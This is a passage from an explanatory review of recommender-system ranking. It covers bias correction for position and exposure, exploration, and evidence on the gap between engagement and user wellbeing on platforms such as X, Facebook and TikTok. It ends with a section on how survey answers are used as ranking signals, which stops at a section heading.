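Some logs record too little for any of these methods. The news app that Park examined records which articles it listed for each user each day, but not whether an article appeared on the screen or whether the app made the list before or after the user's click.

Estimated propensities are never exact. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating small propensities was tolerable and could even help, but underestimating them could be harmful. A click with a true propensity of 0.1 should count as 10, but it counts as 100 if the estimate is 0.01.

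### Reducing the variance

*Clipping* sets a floor $\tau$ under the propensities, so that no click counts for more than $1/\tau$. This reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias, and a floor of 1 removes the correction altogether. With a floor of 0.4, the lower item in the example scores 45 × 2.5/1,000 = 0.11, which is still higher than the top item's score. With a floor of 0.5, it scores 0.09, which is again lower than the top item's score.

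A *doubly robust* estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. Let $m_n$ be the predicted rating for case $n$, $y_n$ the actual rating, and $o_n$ equal to 1 if the rating is visible and 0 if not. The estimate of the average rating is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[m_n + \frac{o_n}{p_n}\,(y_n - m_n)\right]$$

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right. If the propensities are right, $o_n/p_n$ averages 1, so the predictions cancel and the actual ratings remain. If the predictions are right on average, $y_n - m_n$ averages zero, so wrong propensities introduce no bias.

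The doubly robust estimate also has lower variance when its predictions are reasonable. Say 1,000 people watched a film, each had a 10% chance of rating it, and by luck 110 of them did, with an average of 3.2 stars. Plain weighting gives 110 × 3.2 × 10/1,000 = 3.52, which is too high only because ten more people than expected rated the film. A doubly robust estimate with a crude prediction of 3 stars for everyone gives 3 + 110 × 0.2 × 10/1,000 = 3.22. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 would also solve the problem here, and Schnabel and colleagues found that this often reduced the variance but introduced a small bias.

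Using the formula requires knowing whether each outcome was visible, but a click log doesn't show whether the user saw an item they did not click. Researchers have therefore adapted the estimator to clicks. *Recent Advances in the Foundations and Applications of Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) lists papers that do this.

### Scoring a ranking that nobody has used

The same weights can estimate how a new ranking would perform before anyone sees it, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. Suppose the platform in the example is thinking of swapping its two items. The corrected rates predict 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 135 clicks for the item that moves up and 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 30 for the one that moves down. The total would rise from 135 to 165. For a log of many searches, Joachims and colleagues score a new ranking by

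$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{clicks}} \frac{\text{position in the new ranking}}{p_{\text{position when clicked}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of searches and a lower score is better. Results without clicks drop out of this formula, so nobody has to guess whether a missing click meant dislike. In the film experiment by Schnabel and colleagues, weighting gave an average quality score of 51.98 for one set of recommendations whose true score was 52.00, while the unweighted estimate was 313.

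These predictions assume that people who see an item respond to it the same way wherever it appears. But searchers may click a top result partly because they trust the search engine, and an item may look better or worse depending on the items next to it. Joachims and colleagues note that the model can be extended to include trust.

The method also can't evaluate items that the old system never showed, because they have no clicks to weight. Without weighting, old logs favour systems similar to the one that produced them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) warns about this for the film ratings of MovieLens, a research site whose data many recommender papers use. MovieLens recommends films by collaborative filtering (learning from the ratings of similar users), so new systems that use it will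 probably look better on MovieLens data than they are.

### Feedback loops and popularity bias

A recommender that trains on its own results can make a chance early lead permanent. For example, two equally good songs might each be played by 10% of the people who see them. By chance, one starts at the top of the list, where 90% of people see it, and the other starts lower, where 30% do. After the list has been shown 1,000 times, the songs have 90 plays and 30 plays. A system that ranks by plays keeps the first song on top, and after 10,000 showings the count is 900 to 300. This is one source of *popularity bias*, the tendency to recommend popular items more than people's preferences justify.

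Chaney and colleagues simulated such loops with 100 users whose preferences never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and every user chose one item, guided by preference and rank. The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When they trained the recommenders once, after 50 rounds, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect then faded. When they retrained after every round, this excess similarity kept growing for every system except random recommendation, and users didn't benefit correspondingly more from the items. Users who benefited less also tended to be those whose choices had become most alike. In a preliminary test, weighting the data increased users' benefit and made their choices less alike.

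More recent simulations on real datasets gave similar results. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each person's consumption became less diverse over time with every recommender tested, as long as people adopted recommendations at a fixed rate. But simulated users follow rules chosen by the researchers, so evidence from live platforms is more valuable.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a live recommender system gained from reserving some slots for new or little-watched videos. The system ran on a Google short-video service with billions of users. Once a video had enough positive interactions, it lost access to the reserved slots and had to compete normally. An ordinary A/B test would have hidden the effect, because a video discovered by one group of users becomes popular in the other group too. So they split the videos as well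 as the users, for example by letting 5% of users see only 5% of the videos.

Over three months, 48% more videos went on to collect over 10,000 positive interactions than under the regular system, and 54% more went on to collect over 10 million. The regular system had therefore been overlooking future hits as well as niche videos, at least as measured by engagement.

### Exploration

Reserving slots in this way is a form of *exploration*, which means showing items partly to learn about them. The simplest method fills a small share of slots at random. Thompson sampling is more selective. It draws a click rate for each item at random from the values the system currently considers plausible, giving likelier values more weight, and ranks items by these draws. An item with an estimated click rate of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.12 will sometimes draw 0.25 and be shown, while an item at 0.10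 with a standard error of 0.01 almost never will. Random choice also gives every item a known propensity above zero, which the weighting methods require.

Exploration is hard to justify in a short launch test. Su and colleagues note that regular A/B tests often show neutral or negative effects on engagement, because users immediately see more items the system is unsure about, while the benefits arrive later. These short-term losses do seem to be shrinking. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live test in which a new method made more items available for recommendation with fewer exploratory showings, and users were more satisfied with what they saw.

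Tests that compare two learning algorithms are also misleading if each algorithm trains on the other's data as well as its own, because an algorithm that explores poorly benefits from the data collected by one that explores well. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias" and cites a field experiment that demonstrated it on a production-scale recommender.

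Luo and colleagues describe what may be accidental exploration. For one week in 2022, a short-video platform promoted clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system raised the clips' ranking scores for a random group of users, stopping for each user once they had received one. About 18% of this group got a clip, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use across the whole treated group rose by 14.75% and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

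Their explanation is that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The clips produced the missing data, and the system changed the feeds accordingly. The experiment was randomized, so the rise in use is convincing, but the explanation is less certain. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in the treated group's recommendations rose by only 0.58% of its usual level, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.89%. People who stay up later may also get a different mix of videos because of the hour. Users played a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category, which could mean better matching or a change in the users.

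### What a perfect correction would recover

If the explanation is right, the system became better at predicting what people watch at 2 a.m., and people slept less than the campaign's organizers intended. Correcting for exposure improves the estimate of what people would click or watch if they saw everything, but that may still differ from what they value.

The simulation by Chaney and colleagues mostly leaves out this difference, because its users know on average 98% of an item's value before they choose it. Joachims and colleagues prove that, given enough data, mistaken clicks do not change which ranking is best. But their proof assumes that people click by mistake on every irrelevant item at the same rate, and tempting titles violate this assumption. In the earlier Bayes example, satisfying items had a click rate of 10% and tempting ones 15%. The two items on the page have these same rates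 after correction. If the lower item is the tempting one, the raw clicks ranked the two correctly by accident, and the correction moves the worse item to the top.

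## The gap between engagement and what users want

Critics of engagement ranking argue that a platform that maximizes engagement will fail its users even if it corrects perfectly for position and exposure. Their argument has four premises:

1. People often act against their considered preferences.
2. Engagement data records these acts along with all the others, and nothing in the log separates them.
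3. A system that ranks by predicted engagement selects the items that provoke them.
4. Users don't correct the system by leaving.

If all four premises hold, a platform can raise engagement while lowering user value, even if everyone who works there wants the opposite. The evidence is much stronger for some premises than for others.

### A session with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a well-meaning party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. The platform in the paper's model similarly tries to maximize the user's utility but can observe only how long each session lasts.

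The user in the model has two selves. The reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones, while the impulsive self only reacts to the item on the screen. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective self, but consuming it means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". When that happens, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

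A visit therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user sees $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v - W$ on each. Afterward, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and the user loses $W$ on each. The expected session length $T$ and net utility $S$ are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

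The reflective self foresees all this and doesn't visit the platform if $E[S]$ would be negative.

The table shows two cases with invented numbers, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$. In one, an item's value stays at 1.5 as moreishness rises. In the other, more moreish items are also better, so value rises with $p$.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Net utility if $\bar v = 1.5$ | Net utility if $\bar v = 1.5 + 0.4p$ |
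|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | stays away | stays away |

When the items' value is fixed, every increase in moreishness lengthens the visit and makes the user worse off. When their value rises with moreishness, increasing $p$ makes the user better off up to $p = 0.5$ and worse off after that. Each of the first ten items gains 0.4 in value per unit of $p$, for a total gain of 4 per unit. The loss from the impulsive phase grows by $1/(1-p)^2$ per unit, which reaches 4 at $p = 0.5$. More engagement therefore means less user value whenever the extra time comes from the impulsive phase and the items don't improve enough to offset it.

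In both cases, engagement peaks at the last point before the user gives up on the platform, where the net utility of a visit is zero. The platform would see sessions grow steadily and then stop altogether when the user goes "cold turkey". The platform can't predict this from session length, because an average visit of 14 items may have a net utility of 1, as in the table, or 7, if the content has no moreishness and the reflective self wants it for longer ($q \approx 0.93$).

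So the fourth premise is partly false in this model, because users leave once a visit has a negative value for them. The threat of leaving keeps their utility from falling below zero but doesn't guarantee them more than that. The model also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, and that the reflective self is right about what is good for them. The second assumption is disputable, because a person who enjoys an hour of clips and disapproves of it afterward wasn't obviously mistaken while watching.

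### Losing value without an inner conflict

Engagement ranking can fail even users who never act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the option they value most. On each visit the platform recommends two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody, and taking neither item is worth 0. Niche items are worth $(1-s)/s$ to their fans, a small share $s$ of users, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value across users is zero. Each option's value also varies at random from visit to visit.

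Engagement here is the chance that the user takes an item, so an item the user loves counts the same as one the user barely likes. Suppose 10% of users are fans, who value niche items at 9. If the platform offers two popular items, users take one on 84% of visits, and the average utility is 1.86. If it offers one popular and one niche item, users take one on only 78% of visits, because most users then have only one acceptable option, but the average utility rises to 2.17.

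Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform maximizes engagement by never showing those items, so it never learns who the fans are. Their alternative first shows every user one popular item and one niche item, then updates the probability that the user is a fan after each choice. If that probability falls below the share of fans in the population, it goes back to showing two popular items. With very rare fans and a platform that cares only about the current visit, this lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. If each visit counts 99% as much as the one before, the engagement loss shrinks to 0.12% and the utility gain grows to 53.4%, because the platform experiments on a few visits and benefits from what it learned on all the later ones.

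The 53% follows from the model's assumptions and is not an estimate for any real platform. A fan's value in the model grows as fans become rarer, so fans add about 1 to the average utility however few there are, and 1 is about 54% of 1.86. The asymmetry between a tiny loss and a large gain is more persuasive, and it also appeared in numerical tests where the platform did not know how users' values were distributed. The remedy is the same kind of exploration that helped new videos on Google's short-video service, but here it improves a quantity that the platform never measures.

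### Acting against considered preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) studied how often people's choices conflict with their ideals. They showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked how much each person would "actually" want to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one model to predict the "actual" answers and another to predict the "ideal" ones. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, using one of the two models or a random draw.

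The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. When offered the recommended article or a random one, 52% chose the recommendation if it came from the "actual" model and 40% if it came from the "ideal" model. Everyone then read the recommended article. On a seven-point scale, readers of the "ideal" picks rated the article higher for making them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and for being a good use of their time (4.26 against 3.87), but lower for enjoyment (3.52 against 4.02).

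People were thus less likely to choose the articles that left them feeling better off, as the first premise predicts. But they also enjoyed the articles they chose more often. The experiment seems to show a conflict between two things a reader wants, such as a paternity scandal and advice on personal finance, more than it shows compulsive clicking. Many people had no such conflict, at least over the ten articles on offer. If the three groups were equal in size, the two models picked the same article for about four in ten people.

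Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared the content people said they wanted with the content they reacted to. American social media users aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. In the very small final sample of 20 people, participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their reactions did not favour these sources.

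The study can't show how common the gap is, because its researchers deliberately excluded people without one. They found only four such people, compared with 34 who had a gap, but their definition of a gap was broad. People met it if they reacted to low-quality news and gave that kind of content no more than one coin, when an even split would give each post 1.25 coins. Someone who mildly disliked such news and tapped a reaction to it once during a hurried minute would therefore count as having a gap.

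### Which actions carry the conflict

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied which kinds of engagement depart from what people say they care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users and asked how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these people followed. For various sets of posts, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each person's values and the values expressed in the posts. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

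| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| In posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| In posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| In posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| In posts X promoted to the "For You" feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |

In these data, likes and reposts are fairly good evidence of people's values, while replies are almost no evidence. Only Democrats' replies have a negative correlation, and it is small. Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, reports in its news article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures don't support that for engagement in general.

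The finding about replies also rests on very little data. The researchers had value labels for 961 engagement events from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement events, which would be about 65. If the finding holds up, it matters because X's published code gives a reply far more weight than a like, and the earlier model of Twitter notifications also treated replies as strong evidence of value.

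The second premise is therefore much truer of some actions than others. A platform that gives more weight to likes and reposts may move closer to what people say they value, while one that gives more weight to replies because they take effort may move further away.

### What the ranking adds

People might see angry posts because of how their feed is ranked or because they follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) designed an audit to separate these effects in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their personalized feed while hiding them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, without having browsed either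 feed first. For each tweet, they said what they thought the author felt, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The table gives the difference between the personalized feed and the newest-first one, in standard deviations (SD) of ratings in the newest-first feed.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
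| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true of scales with few options, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that a random tweet from the personalized feed is angrier than a random newest-first tweet 63% of the time. A difference of −0.18 SD would mean that readers prefer the newest-first tweet in 55% of pairs of political tweets. So the ranking had a clear effect on anger but a modest one on how much people wanted the political tweets.

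For tweets as a whole, the personalized feed came out slightly ahead. In the same bell-curve terms, a personalized tweet would beat a chronological one 52% of the time. This counts against the claim that engagement ranking serves users worse than no ranking at all. The result is still poor for a system meant to pick out what each person wants, because sorting by time ignores preferences beyond which accounts a person follows.

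These results come from one platform in one month, with a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. People also don't normally stop and rate every tweet. The audit measured single tweets, so it can't show how months of such a feed affect a person. As Milli and colleagues point out, the algorithm also influences the newest-first feed, since people follow accounts that it has shown them and authors learn what it promotes.

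In another audit of X, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) controlled which feed 243 users saw in late 2023, giving each user one week of the algorithmic feed and one week of the chronological feed in random order. The algorithmic feed showed less news overall, and its sources were less extreme, less aligned with the user's politics and slightly more reliable than those in the chronological feed. The researchers had predicted the opposite on all three measures of the sources. The two audits are compatible, because Wang and colleagues rated news sources while Milli and colleagues rated what tweets said. A tweet can attack the other party without linking to a news site, or link to a moderate newspaper while expressing anger about the story.

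Epstein and colleagues found the largest mismatch, but their measure is also the least direct. The posts in users' networks matched the users' values reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.30 for both Democrats and Republicans. Among those posts, however, the ones that X was more likely to promote correlated negatively with users' values, at −0.15 overall. The feed promoted posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. In a second study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Any harm thus seems to fall mostly on Democrats, and the feed may serve Republicans' values about as well as chance.

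Epstein and colleagues suggest that the cause is the loop Nikita Bier blamed for ragebait, in which Democrats' angry replies to posts they dislike bring them more of those posts. They acknowledge they have not tested this causally. Holding a value is also different from wanting to read about it. A nurse who ranks caring first may still prefer jokes in her feed, which would count as misalignment in the correlation. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about particular tweets, which may partly explain why the gap they found is smaller and limited to politics.

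### Why users stay

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that people choose to open the app. If the feed were bad for them, they would leave, and a platform that cares about retention would notice. Behaviour seems to support this defence. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's own randomized tests, people spent more time on the platform with the personalized feed than with the chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-week field experiment on X in 2023 that also found more engagement with the algorithmic feed.

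Retention contains some information about considered preferences. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people said they were more likely to use the "ideal" service again and would pay more for it. But willingness to return differed by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, while clicks differed by 12 percentage points in the opposite direction. A platform would see the difference in clicks within hours but might need a long experiment to detect the effect on return visits, if stated intentions lead to visits at all.

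Leaving also requires users to notice that something is wrong. When Wang and colleagues switched users from one feed to the other, the users' behaviour changed significantly but their opinions of the platform hardly did. The users Epstein and colleagues studied believed that X promoted values weakly in line with their own (correlations of 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats), but the measured correlations were negative for both groups.

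Economists have tested the defence more directly by getting people to stop using social media. Kleinberg and colleagues summarize this work as finding that people who are induced to stop don't appear less happy, and some appear happier. In the best-known experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The users' reported well-being improved slightly, though they knew less about the news, and they used Facebook less even after the payments ended.

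In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people a way to limit their own future screen time. People content with their habits would have no reason to set a limit, but the offer reduced use substantially. Using an economic model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This strongly supports the first premise and shows why people with these problems find it hard to leave. The other 69% of use has other causes, so people may well defend most of the time they spend on these platforms.

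Some users stay on a platform because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Students wanted payment to give up a platform on their own, which by the usual economic standard means they benefit from it. But on average they would have paid to have other students leave along with them, so a student may open the app every day and still wish it did not exist.

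The deactivation and collective-trap experiments both concern whole platforms, so neither isolates the effect of the ranking. A strictly chronological Instagram could also trap students if being absent meant being left out. The defence needs to infer that the feed serves people from the fact that they come back. The experiments undermine that inference, but they don't prove that a different ranking would make people better off.

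### For and against trusting what users say

All the evidence of a gap so far depends on people's reports of what they want, feel or value. Economists usually trust behaviour more, because people can state a preference without giving anything up. They may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, or describe the reader they would like to be. If someone asks for even-handed political reporting but never opens any, a feed that follows the request wastes space on articles that person doesn't read.

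Khambatta and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. Participants rated the "ideal" articles higher both before and after reading them, so their ideals predicted something about the experience. But the later ratings are also self-reports, and "This made me better off" is the respectable thing to say about an article on personal finance, whether or not it changes what the reader does with money. The experiment measured outcomes only by questionnaire, so it can't distinguish a real benefit from a flattering answer.

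Milli and colleagues examined how a feed would change if it were ranked by users' stated preferences. They sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by the answer to "do you want to be shown tweets like this?" (yes, indifferent or no) and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's feed, the selected tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan, and readers felt happier. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The selected tweets were less hostile toward the reader's own side but about as hostile toward the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

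That runs against *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), which argues that algorithms trained on quick, automatic behaviour learn the biases behind it, and that more deliberate signals should be less biased. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of the paper's Facebook evidence, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to others of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. The Twitter audit found the opposite for politics. A possible explanation is that, on reflection, many people would be ashamed to prefer their own race but see nothing wrong with avoiding their political opponents. In that case, a question that makes people stop and think would reduce the first bias but not the second.

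The results of Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia's study of young adults were more hopeful. When participants arranged posts into an ideal news feed, they put trustworthy sources near the top and kept about as much political variety as in a feed sorted by engagement. However, they were designing the feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or an 18-year-old with no fixed views. The researchers chose this set-up to get judgements about what a feed should be like and to make participants less concerned with looking good, but participants may have chosen more political variety for someone else than they would want for themselves.

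*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes feeds that users rank by values they choose. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched those values. Epstein, who worked on the project, told 404 Media that people who see only content aligned with their values would be living in "a very scary and dark reality". He suspects that many people would ask for diverse content if they thought about it, though he said he has no data for this.

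The loss of opposing views in the Twitter audit may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of them for engagement, so the pool may have held few civil posts from the other side for people who would welcome them. The result also depended on how the researchers handled ties, which were common because each tweet could get only one of three scores. In the main version they broke ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without out-group hostility, the feed contained much less hostility than either of the original feeds and did not show readers more from their own side. This version used the same user answers but added a goal that the researchers had chosen.

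## Survey answers as ranking signals

Participants in the Twitter audit were each shown only about 20 tweets, so they could rate every one. A platform shows far too many items for users to rate them all, so it has to rank mostly by predicted survey answers.

### What platforms ask

Unlike an item-level survey, a user-level survey covers a whole session or the platform in general. YouTube, for example, has asked visitors to its home page whether they had seen too many "clickbait" videos that day. The answers can reveal a problem with the feed, but not which videos the model should rank higher or lower.

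A like resembles a survey answer, but other people can see it and the user decides when to give one. As Cunningham and colleagues note, a small share of users often accounts for most engagement. A platform can send surveys at random, so they are harder to game and also reach people who never press a button. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) describes in-feed survey answers as a stronger and less ambiguous signal than likes or clicks.

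The most detailed recent accounts come from the platforms' own engineers:

- Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes Facebook's "true interest" survey.
- Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, compare three questions on a large platform. All of them work at Meta.
- Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, cover Kuaishou.
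- Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, cover TikTok.

| Platform | What it asks about an item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | "What did you think of this video?" | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Instagram | "Is this post worth your time?" | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Facebook Reels | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Meta |
| Platform in the Meta study | How likely the user is to return "to view more posts like this" | Bakhshi and colleagues |
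| Kuaishou | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Li and colleagues |
| TikTok | Whether the user liked the video, and in another survey whether it is suitable for TikTok | Yu and colleagues |

### From a few answers to a score for every item

The platform first decides when to ask a survey question. Facebook picks viewing sessions at random. In the study by Bakhshi and colleagues, the question could follow any recommended video, including one the user had skipped. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so it gets no answers about videos that people leave at once. It shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and users respond less than 2% of the time, which yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

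Next, the platform trains a model on the answers. Facebook converts its five-point scale to yes or no, then trains a small model to predict the answer from the main ranker's existing predictions and some new features. In its simplest form, this is a value model whose weights come from survey answers instead of staff. It might learn that a high predicted chance of a reply and a low predicted chance of a like usually mean a poor match. Of the videos that Facebook's earlier rule of thumb classed as matching someone's interests, 48.3% did match. The new model raises that share to 63.2%, and it finds 66.1% of the matching videos, up from 45.4%.

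Kuaishou trains its ranker continuously, and the few survey answers would be lost among the clicks and views. Li and colleagues therefore let survey answers update only a small add-on to the network and a separate branch that predicts satisfaction. Another training term, adapted from direct preference optimization, trains the main ranker to score videos people called satisfying above ones they did not. The satisfaction branch is used only in training, and the main ranker alone orders the feed.

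The prediction can enter the ranking in several ways. TikTok multiplies the predicted probability of each survey answer by a weight and adds the results to the scores for likes, follows and so on. Bakhshi and colleagues change the score only when the model is fairly sure. With $\hat p$ as the predicted chance that the user would say they are likely to return, the adjustment is

$$
\text{adjustment} =
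\begin{cases}
+\alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76\\
-\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38\\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

A video at 0.80 gains $\alpha$, one at 0.20 loses $0.18\beta$, and one at 0.50 keeps its score. The engineers set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost, but accepted 60% accuracy for demotions. About four in ten demoted videos would therefore be ones the user would have rated favourably in a survey. Other systems use predicted satisfaction as a reward for reinforcement learning.

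Finally, the platform runs a live test, and staff choose the weights or the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Survey answers replace some guesses about what a click or reply means, but staff must still judge how much satisfaction should count relative to watch time.

### YouTube's multitask ranker

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube used one model to predict both engagement and satisfaction. The system ranked candidates for the next video based on the one someone was watching. Its engagement objectives included clicks and watch time, and its satisfaction objectives included likes and ratings. It combined the predictions into one score.

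Separate models for each objective would leave the satisfaction models with too little data. A single shared network has the opposite problem, because what helps to predict clicks may hurt the prediction of ratings. YouTube's solution was a *multi-gate mixture of experts*. Several small networks, the experts, process the same input, and each task has its own gate that decides how much to use each expert. For task $k$ and input $x$, the prediction is

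$$\hat y_k = h_k\!\left(\sum_i g_{k,i}(x)\, f_i(x)\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the output of expert $i$, the gate's weights $g_{k,i}$ add up to 1, and $h_k$ is a small network for that task alone. With three experts, the click task might use weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rating task 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Both learn from the second expert, while the first specializes in clicks and the third in ratings. The gates depend on the input, so the mix can differ between a music video and a lecture.

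A small side network, the "shallow tower", takes the video's position in the list as input and adds its output to the main network's output before the model converts the total into a probability. Suppose the main network gives a video log-odds of −2.2, which is a click probability of 10%. If the top position adds 1.1, the predicted probability there is 25%. When the system ranks new candidates, it leaves out the position and scores each video on the main network's output. During training, the engineers also hid the position in 10% of cases so that the model would not depend on it too much.

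This correction doesn't require randomly swapping results, unlike the search experiment described earlier. But the model can separate position from appeal only if similar videos have appeared in different positions. If the old ranker always put the best videos on top, the side network may learn some of their appeal as an effect of position.

*How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) reports that in live tests the mixture of experts raised both engagement and survey-measured satisfaction, and the shallow tower raised engagement. The first result shows that a better model can improve both at once. It doesn't show how much engagement YouTube would give up for satisfaction when the two conflict, because that depends on the weights in the final score.

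### Wording

Small changes to a question can change what it measures. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Asking whether a video was worth someone's time barely separates decent videos from excellent ones, because the bar is low. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

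How strongly answers to two survey questions correlate also depends on the topic. Bakhshi and colleagues found that for content such as learning and DIY, answers about returning correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69 on average) than with interest (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, they correlated more strongly with interest (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). A platform that switches questions may therefore move whole categories up or down in its ranking.

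In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world", which invites people to judge a post's effect on others. One internal analysis found that posts with very wide reach scored lower on this question than average posts. But former employees have said the company chose the wording because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. If a platform does this, the survey is weak evidence that users independently wanted the demotion.

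### How well models predict the answers

One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual survey answers. The predictions therefore account for only about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). If predictions and answers both followed a bell curve, the model would put two random items in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

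Weak predictions can still be useful, because a ranker picks a few items from many. Under the same assumption, showing only the 10% of candidates with the highest predictions would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. Part of the error comes from noise in the answers, since people tap at random or change their minds, and no model could predict that. Yu and colleagues describe random answers as an unsolved problem at TikTok.

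A more basic difficulty is that these models rely heavily on predicted engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues found that their survey answers shared little information with engagement signals such as likes and shares, which they took as proof that the survey adds something new. But the less the answers are related to engagement, the less accurately a model built mainly on engagement predictions can predict them. Their model also uses details of the content and negative feedback, which should help somewhat. At the workshop, several platforms said that the same model's performance varied with the content, for example between cats and politics, and that they might need extra surveys where it did badly.

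### Who answers

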